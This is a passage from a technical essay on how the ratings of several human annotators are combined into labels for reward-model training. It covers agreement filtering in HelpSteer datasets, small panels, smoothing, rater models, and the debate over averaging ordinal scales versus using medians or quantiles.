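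Excluding the labels of 0 has a similar effect on the preference data. Annotators cannot answer 0, so three annotations within 2 points of each other can have different signs only if all of them are -1 or 1. Any such mixture averages to -1/3 or 1/3 and rounds to 0. Excluding the zeros therefore removes every task on which the three remaining annotators disagreed about the better response. If the annotators on the other tasks agreed on the direction but chose "slightly better", "better" or "much better" at random, and all six answers were equally common overall, kappa would still be 0.86. The reported 0.878 is therefore weak evidence that annotators agreed about the strength of a preference.

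Some of the improvement in HelpSteer2 is probably real. Between the first two figures, the team clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as judging helpfulness when the prompt's instructions are unclear. Clearer guidelines can make annotators agree more without any ratings being removed. But the team also removed annotators and outlying ratings in that stage, so the figures don't show how much the clarification contributed.

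### The case for filtering

The developers mainly argue that noisy labels make poor training data. Wang and colleagues report that their early work on HelpSteer2 suggested that agreement between annotators was crucial for training, because inconsistent scores can make it harder for a model to learn what earns a high score. They chose the 2-point limit as a compromise between reducing noise and keeping enough data, and they acknowledge that some differences come from subjectivity or individual preferences rather than misunderstanding. For the preference data, they wanted to avoid training on tasks where they could not confidently estimate a true preference. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues interpret a wide spread as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important.

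These reasons are strongest if most disagreement is error. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of HelpSteer2 suggests that most of it isn't, and a filter based on agreement can't separate differences in taste from carelessness.

In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, the reward model trained on the filtered preferences scored 1.4 points higher on RewardBench than one trained on all annotations without the spread filter. However, every item in RewardBench has one right answer, so the benchmark can't show whether filtering does harm on prompts where reasonable people differ. The filtered training data contains few such prompts, but the reward model will still have to score the policy's responses to them.

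The filter can also treat groups of annotators differently because they use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labels cluster near -2 and 2 for general, science and programming tasks, but near 0 for multilingual tasks. One company managed the multilingual annotators, who gave cautious answers more often, and another managed the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second company may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. If cautious annotators split two to one with ratings of -1, -1 and 1, the task becomes a tie and is not used in reward model training. If bolder annotators split the same way with -2, -2 and 2, two more annotations would produce a majority of three, and the task could enter the training set with a clear winner.

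### What a small panel misses

The other approach starts from the fact that three to five people are a small sample. If 20% of the population would rate a response "severe", the chance that none of three randomly chosen raters holds this view is $0.8^3$, or 51%. The table gives the chance of missing a view for other panel sizes and for rarer views.

| Share of people with the view | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters | 20 raters |
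|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Three raters can only produce shares of 0, 33%, 67% or 100%, so they either miss a view held by 20% of people or exaggerate it to at least 33%. Discarding outliers then makes the view less likely to count. If one rater chose "severe" and two chose "harmless", the HelpSteer developers would bring in two more raters, but three of the five ratings would have to be "severe" to outvote the rest. If 20% of people hold a view, the chance that at least three of five random raters hold it is only about 6%.

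Adding more raters would solve the problem but cost more. The cheaper alternative is to use information from the rest of the dataset, such as how people usually rate similar items or how a particular rater usually behaves.

### Smoothing and standardising

Smoothing mixes the observed shares with a prior, meaning a guess about the shares before anyone has rated the item. If $p_k$ is the share of the panel that chose category $k$ and $q_k$ is the prior share, the estimate is

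$$\hat{p}_k = \gamma\, q_k + (1-\gamma)\, p_k,$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. A natural choice for the prior is the average distribution over all items in the dataset. Suppose that on average 50% of harm ratings are 0, 20% are 1, and 10% fall in each of the categories 2, 3 and 4. If three raters all give a response 0 and $\gamma$ is 0.3, the estimated shares are 85%, 6%, 3%, 3% and 3%. The estimate no longer rules out a "severe" rating just because three people didn't give one. If one of the three did give a 4, smoothing would lower the estimated share of 4s from 33% to 26%.

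Developers can choose $\gamma$ by checking predictions against items with many ratings, and $\gamma$ should usually be smaller for larger panels. Smoothing reduces the average error but can't identify contested items, because it gives the same estimate to every response with the same three ratings. The estimate therefore includes some disagreement even for a response that everyone would call harmless.

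Standardising deals with scale use instead of sample size. For each rater $j$, the developer calculates the mean $m_j$ and standard deviation $d_j$ of all that person's ratings, then replaces each rating $s_{ij}$ of item $i$ with

$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - m_j}{d_j}.$$

Say two raters both give a response 3 for harm. The first rater's scores average 2.5 and the second's average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Their standardised ratings are 0.5 and 2, so the 3 from the second, more lenient rater counts as stronger evidence of harm.

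This calculation uses means, so it assumes evenly spaced categories. It also assumes that all raters saw comparable items. A rater who received the worst responses would look harsh, and standardising would wrongly make those responses look better. Large annotation projects are exposed to this problem. HelpSteer2 reports that individual annotators rarely rated the same set of samples. If a rater gives high harm scores because they recognise harms that others overlook, standardising removes that judgement along with any habit of choosing high numbers.

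### Models of raters and items

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that majority voting, which counts every rater equally, assumes that raters are equally reliable and statistically independent. Weighted voting allows for differences in reliability, but it requires good weights. Rater models estimate these from the ratings themselves, usually without any known correct answers.

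The classic version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, gives each rater a table with the probability that they will choose each category for every possible true category. One rater might give a 4 to half of the items whose true harm level is 3. The model would treat a 4 from that person as evidence for a true level of 3 or 4. This handles harshness well, but it ignores the order of the categories and needs a lot of data. With five categories, each table has 20 free values, so a project with 1,000 raters would have to estimate 20,000.

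Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2013), in *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data*, use the order of the categories and need fewer values per rater. Their model assumes that each item has a true score $z_i$ on a continuous scale. A rater who pays attention perceives that score with some error:

$$x_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(z_i,\ \frac{1}{\tau_j\,\delta_i}\right).$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the rater's expertise and $\delta_i$ is larger for easier items. Skilled raters and easy items therefore produce small errors. The rater reports the category that contains $x_{ij}$, with the boundaries fixed at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5 on a five-point scale. In the model, each rater also has their own probability of giving a random category regardless of the item.

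An algorithm estimates the scores and each rater's quality together. It gives more weight to raters whose answers are close to the current estimates, updates the estimates using the new weights, and repeats until the estimates settle. A large error on a difficult item counts less against a rater than the same error on an easy one. The estimated score is roughly a weighted average of the ratings, pulled slightly towards the middle of the scale. If three raters with weights of 4, 4 and 1 give ratings of 2, 2 and 5, their weighted average is 2.33, whereas the ordinary mean is 3.

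Lakshminarayanan and Teh tested the model on two datasets of judgements about how relevant a web page is to a search query. These had about four or five ratings per item, close to HelpSteer. The table gives the mean squared error against reference ratings, which in the Yandex data came from in-house experts.

| Method | Yandex, five-point scale | TREC, three-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most common rating | 0.866 | 0.854 |
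| Median | 0.775 | 0.746 |
| Mean | 0.699 | 0.649 |
| Rater model without item difficulty | 0.653 | 0.675 |
| Rater model with a difficulty for each item | 0.654 | 0.606 |

The best version of the model had about 7% less error than the mean in each collection. Including item difficulty made no difference on the Yandex data, but without it the model did worse than the mean on the TREC data. The model and the mean tied at 0.951 on the Yandex data when scored on how well their estimates ranked pages for the same query. A developer who needs only the order of the responses might gain nothing from the more complex model.

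The benefit was much clearer when the data contained careless raters. Lakshminarayanan and Teh added up to nine random ratings to every Yandex item. The mean, median and most common rating all became much less accurate, but their model lost little accuracy because it learned to give the fake raters little weight.

The same mechanism causes trouble when people disagree for good reasons. The model doesn't account for harshness, so a rater who is consistently one category too high appears inaccurate. A rater with minority values can also lose influence, since the model assumes one true score per item and measures expertise by closeness to it. For a polarised response, it might place the score between the two groups or near the one with more weight, but it can't represent both. Ibrahim and colleagues note that an objective truth doesn't always exist, and that labels can be subjective in areas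 such as medical diagnosis and artistic evaluation.

### Learning to predict what other people would say

Kagrecha and colleagues aim to estimate the distribution of ratings that a large population would give, without using the idea of a true score. They asked whether a trained model could predict that distribution from a few ratings better than smoothing can.

The researchers needed many ratings of every item, so they collected a new dataset. A language model wrote survey questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable people feel discussing politics with relatives at holiday gatherings. The researchers had the questions translated into Thai and paid 40 people in Thailand to answer 1,020 of them on a scale from -5 to 5. They excluded one person's data for having too many neutral answers. The other 39 people were fairly inconsistent. When the same question came up twice, their answers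 changed by 1.5 points on average.

The researchers divided the 39 people at random into 20 whose answers served as input and 19 whose answers served as the target. They then compared two ways of predicting the target group's distribution from the answers of a few people in the input group:

- **Regularised averaging** is the smoothing described above, with the average distribution over all questions as the prior. The researchers tuned $\gamma$ separately for each number of raters.
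- **Learned aggregation** uses a small neural network. It receives each rater's answer as a separate input, and it learns from other questions how those answers relate to the target group's distribution.

Both methods made predictions from the answers of 2 to 18 raters, in 30 random orders. The researchers scored these predictions with a loss on the cumulative distribution, and tested the network only on questions left out of its training. To compare scales, they converted the 11-point answers into five-point and two-point versions.

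The network's advantage depended on the number of categories. On the five-point scale, it matched regularised averaging with about 44% fewer raters (10 instead of 18). On the full 11-point scale, it needed 54% fewer. With two categories, it needed 17 raters instead of 18, a saving that hardly justifies the extra effort.

Kagrecha and colleagues explain the pattern by the information that averaging discards. To estimate the share of people who would answer 1 or lower, regularised averaging counts how many raters did so. Answers of 2 and 4 both count as "higher than 1", so the difference between them doesn't affect this estimate. But that difference can be informative. If a usually harsh rater gives a helpfulness score of 4, other people will probably like the response too, whereas a 2 from the same rater is weaker evidence of their opinions. The network can learn each rater's habits and use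 the exact answer. On a two-point scale, averaging doesn't lose this detail, because only one answer is higher than 1.

The reduction in raters was smaller for quantities closer to those that reward models learn. The researchers repeated the test with losses based on the share of people who gave a positive rather than a negative answer, which corresponds to the share who prefer one response to another. The network then needed 29% fewer raters on the five-point scale and 36% fewer on the 11-point scale.

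The network also needs extra ratings to learn from. In one of the paper's illustrations, a developer has 10,000 items and would normally collect 20 ratings of each, or 200,000 in total. With the network, 14 ratings per item would be enough, but the developer would need another 20 ratings for each of 1,000 training items. The total would be 160,000 ratings, or 20% fewer.

This is good evidence that exact ratings contain information that averaging discards, but it comes from one set of survey questions. Kagrecha and colleagues did not train a reward model. They assume that labels of similar quality would produce similar reward models, so the effect on a policy is untested. Their network also had an unusual advantage, because the same people answered every question. In a project like HelpSteer2, most inputs would be blank for any given response. Kagrecha and colleagues suggest that a network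 could handle a few missing answers if its input also marked which answers were present. With many missing, it might need information about the item and the people who rated it, and probably a larger training set.

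## Averaging the ratings

The simplest way to combine several ratings is to take their mean. A reward model trained with squared error learns the mean even if the developer never calculates it, because the mean minimizes the total squared distance from the ratings.

### Why squared error leads to the mean

Suppose $n$ raters give a response the ratings $s_1, \dots, s_n$, and the developer trains the reward model on each rating separately. If the model outputs $r$, its average loss on that response is

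$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(r-s_j)^2 = (r-\bar{s})^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\bar{s})^2,$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the mean rating. The first term on the right is the loss from training on the mean alone. The second is the variance of the ratings, which doesn't depend on $r$. The loss is therefore lowest at $r=\bar{s}$.

Response C from the invented example has a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 2.49. If the model outputs 2, its loss is 0.81 against the mean and 3.30 against the individual ratings. If it outputs 1.1, the losses are 0 and 2.49. In both cases the two losses differ by the variance, which doesn't depend on the output, so they have the same gradient with respect to the output.

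When every response has the same number of ratings, the two losses differ only by a constant over the whole dataset, so they have the same optimum. The developer who trains on individual ratings will report a higher final loss, but the model is no worse. Apart from the randomness of training, a difference between the two models must come from weighting, rounding or filtering:

- **Weighting.** In training on individual ratings, a response with five ratings counts 5/3 as much as a response with three. If developers collect extra ratings where people disagree and keep them all, contested responses get more weight. This wouldn't matter to a model that could match every mean exactly, but a real model has to compromise between responses.
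- **Rounding.** The means of A, B, C and D are 2, 2, 1.1 and 1. Rounding makes them 2, 2, 1 and 1, which removes the difference between C and D.
- **Filtering.** Discarding ratings, as the HelpSteer2 procedure does, changes the mean itself.

Wang and colleagues chose quadratic-weighted kappa for HelpSteer2 because its scores are ordinal, but trained their reward models on those scores with squared error, which assumes equal steps between categories.

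### Three ways to number one scale

The table shows the mean harm of the four invented responses under three numberings of the harm scale, all of which keep its categories in order.

| Values of the five categories | A | B | C | D | Most to least harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 1 | A and B tie, then C, D |
| 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 | 3 | 7.5 | 3.4 | 1 | B, C, A, D |
| 0, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 4 | 2.6 | 4 | A, then B and D tie, then C |

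In the second numbering, each step is twice as large as the one before, which would suit a developer who considers severe harm far worse than moderate harm. In the third, the step from harmless to slightly harmful takes up half the scale. Response C ranks as the second most harmful under the second numbering and the least harmful under the third. A developer who used the third numbering to pick the safest of the four responses would choose C, which two of the ten raters called severe, over D, which nobody rated above 1.

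### When the spacing cannot change the order

Some pairs of responses keep their order under every numbering. To see which, let $v_k$ be the value of category $k$, and let $g_k = v_{k+1}-v_k$ be the size of the step above it. A rating of 3 is worth $v_0$ plus the first three steps. Averaging over raters, each step counts in proportion to the share of raters who went past it, which is $1-F_k$, where $F$ is the cumulative distribution. On a scale from 0 to $K$, the mean is

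$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} v_k\,p_k = v_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(1-F_k),$$

and the mean of response X minus the mean of response Y is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\left(F_k^{Y}-F_k^{X}\right).$$

If X's cumulative distribution is at or below Y's at every category, and below it for at least one, X has the higher mean whatever the spacing, because all the steps are positive and so no term in the sum is negative. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. If the two cumulative distributions cross, the order of the means depends on the spacing. A numbering that puts nearly the whole range into a step where X's cumulative distribution is higher gives Y the higher mean.

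| Response | 0 or lower | 1 or lower | 2 or lower | 3 or lower | 4 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A's row is never higher than D's, so A is more harmful than D under every numbering. B is more harmful than C for the same reason. The other four pairs cross. For C and D, the difference in means is

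$$-0.6\,g_0 + 0.3\,g_1 + 0.2\,g_2 + 0.2\,g_3.$$

With equal steps of 1, C's mean is 0.1 higher than D's. If the other three steps stay equal, D becomes the more harmful response once the first step is only about 17% wider than each of them.

Cumulative distributions are more likely to cross when ratings are polarised. Half of B's raters chose the lowest category and half chose the highest, so its distribution crosses that of any response whose raters all chose the same middle category. The assumed spacing between categories therefore matters most for responses that raters disagree about.

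### The dispute over treating ratings as quantities

Psychologists routinely average ordered ratings. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed every article mentioning "Likert", a common name for ordered survey scales, in three psychology journals. All the articles that analysed ordinal data (68, according to *Ordinal Models*) used methods meant for quantities. Liddell and Kruschke show that such methods can find a difference where none exists, miss a real one, or reverse the order of two means. Averaging several ordinal measurements doesn't prevent these errors.

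Mean ratings can put two responses in the wrong order even if the boundaries between categories are evenly spaced. For example, raters might form an impression of a response's helpfulness on a hidden continuous scale and report the nearest whole number from 0 to 4. Suppose their impressions are normally distributed, with a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for response P, and a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 2 for response Q. Q has the higher average impression, but its mean rating is 3.02, compared with 3.19 for P. Raters who think Q deserves much more than a 4 can only give it a 4, whereas those who dislike it can choose from several low ratings.

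Liddell and Kruschke recommend ordered-probit models, which estimate the mean and spread of the hidden impressions from the ratings. *Which movie is rated better* (2017) applies one to the star ratings of 30 films. Two films with nearly the same average star rating had very different hidden means. In another pair, the film with the higher average had the lower hidden mean.

*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that ordered probit has the same weakness as the mean. The paper studies surveys in which people describe themselves as, for example, very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Ordered probit can establish which of two groups is happier on average only if hidden happiness has exactly the same variance in both. One group's normal distribution is then a shifted copy of the other's, so their cumulative distributions never cross. If the variances differ, the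 cumulative distributions always cross, and a different choice of hidden scale can reverse the ranking.

For example, suppose we replace every hidden impression $h$ by $-e^{-h/2}$. Better impressions still get higher values, but differences between poor impressions count for more. The average is now about -0.21 for response P and -0.27 for response Q, so P is ahead again. If we transform the category boundaries the same way, both versions predict exactly the same ratings, so collecting more ratings can't show which is right.

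Bond and Lang tested nine areas of happiness research, including the effects of marriage, children and disability. Groups could not be ranked in any of the nine without assumptions about the hidden distribution of happiness, and transformations they considered plausible reversed the standard results. A companion paper, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, describes the nine findings.

One of the two main defences of averaging is that ordinal models rest on equally arbitrary assumptions. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) makes this argument about factor analysis, a method for finding the common causes behind answers to several questions. Simulations that favour ordinal models usually generate their data from hidden normal variables, so the ordinal model is correct by construction. A researcher could just as easily design a simulation that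 favours treating the ratings as continuous. Equal distances between categories are often implausible, but so are distances calculated only from how often people choose each category. On this view, a developer should justify a scoring rule by how well its scores relate to something outside the ratings.

This answers Liddell and Kruschke better than it answers Bond and Lang, who also reject the assumption of normality. The other reply, which is empirical and addresses both, is that people may use rating scales evenly enough for averages to be informative.

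### How uneven the steps are in practice

*A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close ratings are to being cardinal, meaning true quantities, rather than only whether they are ordinal or cardinal. *The comparability of subjective scales* gives some reason to expect them to be close. It proposes that people who want to be understood interpret a scale as they expect others to, which would make their answers comparable as quantities.

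*The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used about 700,000 observations from Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia to test whether satisfaction ratings predict later behaviour. It examined whether people dissatisfied with their home, partner or job later left, and whether people dissatisfied with their health later went to hospital. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single satisfaction number predicted the outcome better than a set of economic and social variables did. The probability of leaving also fell in a nearly straight line as satisfaction rose. These results show that the ratings contain real information, but the nearly straight line supports equal spacing between ratings only if the chance of leaving is itself a linear function of the underlying feeling, and nobody can observe that feeling.

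In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) asked people directly about the spacing. Respondents in the UK and US rated their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then moved a slider for each number along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions so the display wouldn't suggest an answer.

To measure unevenness, Kaiser and Lepinteur scale the steps so that they add up to 1, take their standard deviation, and divide it by the largest value it could have. The result is 0 for equal steps and 1 if a single step covers the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.17. About 36% said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few people scored above 0.5. In a separate test, respondents rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported their actual height,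 which gave an average of 0.14. The numbering 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 scores 0.41 and 0, 4, 6, 7, 8 scores 0.35, so both are about twice as uneven as the average respondent's scale.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also derive a formula for the least uneven spacing that can overturn a result. For two responses on a five-category scale, let $d_k$ be the difference between the shares of raters who went past category $k$, for $k$ from 0 to 3. If the distributions cross, the means become equal at an unevenness of

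$$\frac{|\bar{d}|}{\sqrt{3\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}},$$

provided that this spacing leaves every step positive, as it does here. Beyond that point the order can reverse. The table applies the formula to the invented responses.

| Pair | More harmful with equal steps | Unevenness needed to change this |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | A | impossible |
| B and C | B | impossible |
| A and B | tie | any, unless the middle category stays halfway |
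| C and D | C | 0.04 |
| A and C | A | 0.30 |
| B and D | B | 0.33 |

If the raters' scales are about as uneven as those in the survey, the mean reliably orders four of the six pairs. The exceptions are A versus B and C versus D.

Published results show a similar mixture. Kaiser and Lepinteur reproduced more than 28,000 regression coefficients from 73 economics papers on wellbeing. Renumbering the scale could reverse the sign of about 60% of them, but only 25% could be reversed with an unevenness of 0.20 or less. Almost none of the main results statistically significant at the 5% level could be reversed within that limit. Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, had already found reversals impossible or implausible for a wide range of demographic variables in German data. According to Kaiser and Vendrik, reversals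 are possible only when a variable has different effects at different points in the happiness distribution, which is the regression version of crossing distributions.

The sizes of effects were much less stable than their signs. Across nine papers, the average ratio of the effect of unemployment to the effect of log income varied from about 2 to about 5 under plausible spacings. This is the more worrying result for reinforcement learning, where the sizes of rewards matter as well as their order. A policy may have to trade a small improvement on many prompts against a serious failure on a few, and the spacing determines how much each counts.

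The reassuring results about coefficient signs may not carry over to reward models either. The robust coefficients were estimated precisely, often from thousands of people, whereas each label for a reward model may come from three to five raters. The evidence on spacing also comes mostly from numbered life satisfaction scales. A harm scale with levels described in terms such as "negligible" and "possibly irreversible" gives raters less reason to treat the steps as equal. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) rank the severity of AI harms without numerical distances because they consider precise scores often arbitrary or inconsistently assigned. Developers could repeat the slider test on their own harm scale, but HelpSteer2 and the other rating projects described so far don't report doing so.

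### The case for the mean

The mean uses every rating and the distances between them. If one rater changes a 3 to a 4, the mean always rises, whereas the median or the most common rating may stay the same.

The mean is relatively stable with small panels. Suppose that 10% of a population would rate a response 0, 20% would rate it 1, 40% would rate it 2, 20% would rate it 3 and 10% would rate it 4. The population mean and median are both 2. If a developer draws three raters at random, the variance of their mean is 0.4 and the variance of their median is 0.6. The mean is more precise in this example, although a few careless ratings can distort it more than the median.

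The mean also fits the reinforcement learning objective. If $v_k$ is the true value of a response in category $k$, then $\sum_k v_k\,p_k$ is the expected value according to a randomly chosen rater. Apart from the penalty term in $J$, a reward model trained on these means therefore leads the policy to maximise the average value over prompts, responses and raters. The median lacks this property because the median of a combined group isn't generally the average of its subgroups' medians.

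This argument requires the right values, which raters' perceptions may not supply. Raters could see the five levels of harm as evenly spaced while the developer considers one severe response worse than ten slightly harmful ones. The developer can then replace the ratings with values such as 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15 before averaging. This makes the trade-off between harms an explicit judgement instead of a side effect of how someone numbered the form. Threshold models can learn a spacing from the data, but ratings alone can't show how much worse the developer considers one category than another.

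The numeric values assigned to the ratings matter even if raters never disagree. With the values 0 to 4, a policy that always writes responses unanimously rated 2 has the same average harm as one that writes unanimous 0s half the time and unanimous 4s the other half. If the five ratings are instead assigned the values 0, 1, 3, 7 and 15, the second policy's average harm is 2.5 times the first's.

### What the mean hides

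Suppose ten raters score two responses, A and B, from 0 to 4. All ten give A a 2, while five give B a 0 and five give it a 4. A model trained with squared error should learn to output the mean, 2, for both. The variance of the ratings is 0 for A and 4 for B, but it drops out of the training signal. A and B have the lowest and highest variance among the 55 combinations of ten ratings that average exactly 2.

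Losing this information limits what a developer can do later. A rule such as "block any response that at least 20% of people would call severe" would block B and C but not A or D. No threshold on the mean can reproduce that rule, because A has the same mean as B and a higher mean than C. Renumbering the scale as 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 puts B and C above A and D, but the mean still doesn't give the share of people who would call a response severe. A response that everyone rates 3 would have a mean of 7 under that numbering, close to B's 7.5, even though no one rated it severe.

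Polarisation also weakens the argument that the mean is stable. For a response like B, on which the population is evenly split, the mean of five randomly chosen raters has a standard deviation of 0.89 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 4. In about 6% of such panels, all five raters agree, and the label is 0 or 4. The reward model can reduce these errors by learning from many similar responses, but its prediction then approaches 2, a rating that neither half would give.

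## Median, most common rating and worst-case rules

The mean depends on distances between categories that raters did not supply, while the median, the most common rating and the maximum do not. A model can be trained to predict the median directly with absolute error loss. A variant, quantile loss, can approximate the maximum as closely as a developer wants.

### Absolute error and the pinball loss

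If the reward model's loss is the absolute error $|r-s_j|$ averaged over the raters, the loss is lowest when the output $r$ is the median rating. Raising $r$ slightly brings it closer to every rating above it and further from every rating below it, so the loss falls as long as more ratings lie above $r$ than below it.

The pinball loss generalises this by charging different prices for the two directions of error:

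$$\rho_\tau(s,r) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(s-r) & \text{if } s \ge r,\\ (1-\tau)\,(r-s) & \text{if } s < r.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, this loss is half the absolute error. At $\tau = 0.9$, an output one category too low incurs nine times the loss of an output one category too high. Between categories, the slope of the average loss is $(1-\tau)$ times the share of ratings below the output $r$, minus $\tau$ times the share above. The slope is zero when a share $\tau$ of the ratings lies below $r$, so a model trained with this loss learns to output the $\tau$-quantile. For response C at $\tau = 0.9$, the average loss is 0.99 for an output of 0, 0.49 for an output of 2 and 0.29 for an output of 4.

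The table applies these rules to the four invented responses. Here, the 90th percentile is the lowest category with at least 90% of ratings at or below it. With ten raters, this is the second-highest rating.

| Response | Mean | Median | Most common | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | anything from 0 to 4 | 0 and 4 tie | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
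| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

C is slightly more harmful than D by the mean, less harmful by the median, and far more harmful by the 90th percentile.

Unlike with squared error, training on individual ratings can give a different result from training on each response's summary, even if every response has the same number of ratings. For example, three responses might be so similar that the reward model must give them all the same output, but have ratings of (0, 4, 4), (0, 4, 4) and (0, 0, 0). Their medians are 4, 4 and 0, so training on the medians leads to an output of 4. But five of the nine individual ratings are 0, so training on those leads to an output of 0.

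### What the median keeps and what it costs

Renumbering the categories without changing their order leaves the median of an odd panel in the same category. Balinski and Laraki (2007), in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, prove that among continuous rules meeting four conditions, only the order statistics have this property. These include the highest rating, the second-highest and the median of an odd panel. The rules must treat all raters alike, return a unanimous rating unchanged, and give a result that never falls when a rating rises and always rises when every rating does. They also show that the median minimises the total distance between the ratings and the final grade however far apart the categories are, as long as the distances are the same for all raters.

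When a panel has an even number of raters, taking the point halfway between the middle two ratings makes the result depend again on the spacing between categories. Under the usual numbering, B's halfway point is 2, the middle category. If the categories are numbered 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, it is 7.5, just above the fourth category.

B also causes a problem in training, because its average absolute error is exactly 2 for every output from 0 to 4. Its ratings therefore don't push the reward model in either direction, and the output depends on what the model has learned from other responses. If a single rater switched sides, the output with the lowest error would move to one end of the scale. Balinski and Laraki settle such cases by choosing the less favourable of the two middle ratings. On a harm scale this gives B a 4, so B counts as worse than A, whose raters agreed on 2.

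The median can also stay the same when almost half of the panel change their ratings. C's median would still be 0 if the four raters who saw some harm had all chosen 4 or all chosen 0. This protects the label from careless raters, but it gives no weight to a minority who noticed real harm. If every response from a policy received C's ratings, the policy would have a perfect score on median harm, even though a fifth of the ratings would be "severe".

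The median also tends to produce more ties than the mean because it can take fewer values. With three ratings on a five-level scale, the median has five possible values and the mean has 13. Balinski and Laraki tried the median at a 2006 wine competition in the Bordeaux region, where juries of up to five judges described each wine with one of five terms. A preliminary evaluation found that the grades distinguished the wines correctly, but 97% of the judges' grades fell in three of the five levels, and the evaluator recommended a longer scale.

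Their tie-breaking rule removes the median rating from each list and compares the new medians, repeating this until the medians differ. For example, helpfulness ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 both have a median of 3. After one 3 is removed from each list, the lower of the two middle ratings is 2 for the first response and 3 for the second, so the second wins. The rule separates any two responses with different sets of ratings. It could supply winners for Bradley-Terry training, but it doesn't measure how much better the winner is.

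### The most common rating

The mode minimises zero-one loss, which is 1 whenever the output differs from a rating and 0 otherwise. That loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can't use it directly. A developer would instead train a classifier that gives each category a probability, then take the most probable category.

Relabelling the grades doesn't change which one is the mode either, even if it scrambles their order, because the mode doesn't depend on order. If four raters choose 0 and two each choose 2, 3 and 4, the mode is 0 and the median is 2, although six of the ten rated the response 2 or higher. The mode can also move in the wrong direction. Ratings of 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 have a mode of 3, but if two of the raters who chose 3 decide the response is worse and switch to 4, the mode falls to 0. *Why Majority Judgement is not yet the solution for political elections*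 (2023), which is otherwise critical of electing people by medians, prefers the median to the mode for ordered grades.

When more than half of the raters choose the same category, the median and the mode agree. A majority vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether harm is at least 2, is also a median rule. With an odd number of raters, the vote passes exactly when the median is at least 2. A dataset that labels a response unsafe only if most raters say so therefore ignores a minority who consider it unsafe, just as the median does. C, for example, would be labeled safe by seven votes to three.

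The most common rating also did worst in Lakshminarayanan and Teh's comparison, although they measured squared error, which favours the mean.

### Arguments from voting theory

Much of the case for the median comes from social choice theory, which studies how groups combine their members' votes or grades. One argument is that the median discourages raters from exaggerating. If three raters give a response 1, 3 and 3, the mean is 2.33. The first rater can pull the mean down to 2, closer to their true opinion of 1, by answering 0 instead. The median is 3 either way. Balinski and Laraki show that under any order statistic, such as the median, a rater who wants the final grade to be as close as possible to their own opinion can do no better than report that opinion truthfully.

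Moulin proved the classic result on such rules in 1980, and *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects it with later ones. Moulin's result describes the rules using phantom voters, which are fixed ratings that the organiser adds before taking the median. With ten raters, adding nine phantoms at 4 makes the median equal to the highest rating any rater gave, so even a worst-case rule is strategy-proof in this sense.

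Phantoms in the middle of the scale give different results. If the nine phantoms are evenly spaced from 0.4 to 3.6, the results for A, B, C and D are 2, 2, 1.2 and 1, the same order as the means, and B now has a single value. *Monotonicity and Manipulability of Ordinal and Cardinal Social Choice Functions* points out that strategy-proof rules can handle polarised grades better if they aren't required to rise whenever every grade rises. That requirement rules out phantoms like these. The drawback is that the phantoms' positions depend on an assumed spacing.

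The honesty argument is weaker if raters want something other than a final grade near their own opinion. *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) reports that the median of an odd panel is among the most manipulable rules in its class, by a criterion based on how many kinds of preference make lying profitable. But to lie without risk, a rater must know at least $(n+1)/2$ of the other ratings (three of the other four on a panel of five), the highest requirement in that class.

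Paid annotators rarely know each other's ratings and have little reason to care about the final label, so the argument applies better to feedback from the public, where organised groups may want to move a score. Paid annotators may care about passing quality checks, though. If a company removes people who often disagree with others, as HelpSteer2's supplier did, an annotator does best by guessing the consensus, and no aggregation rule prevents that.

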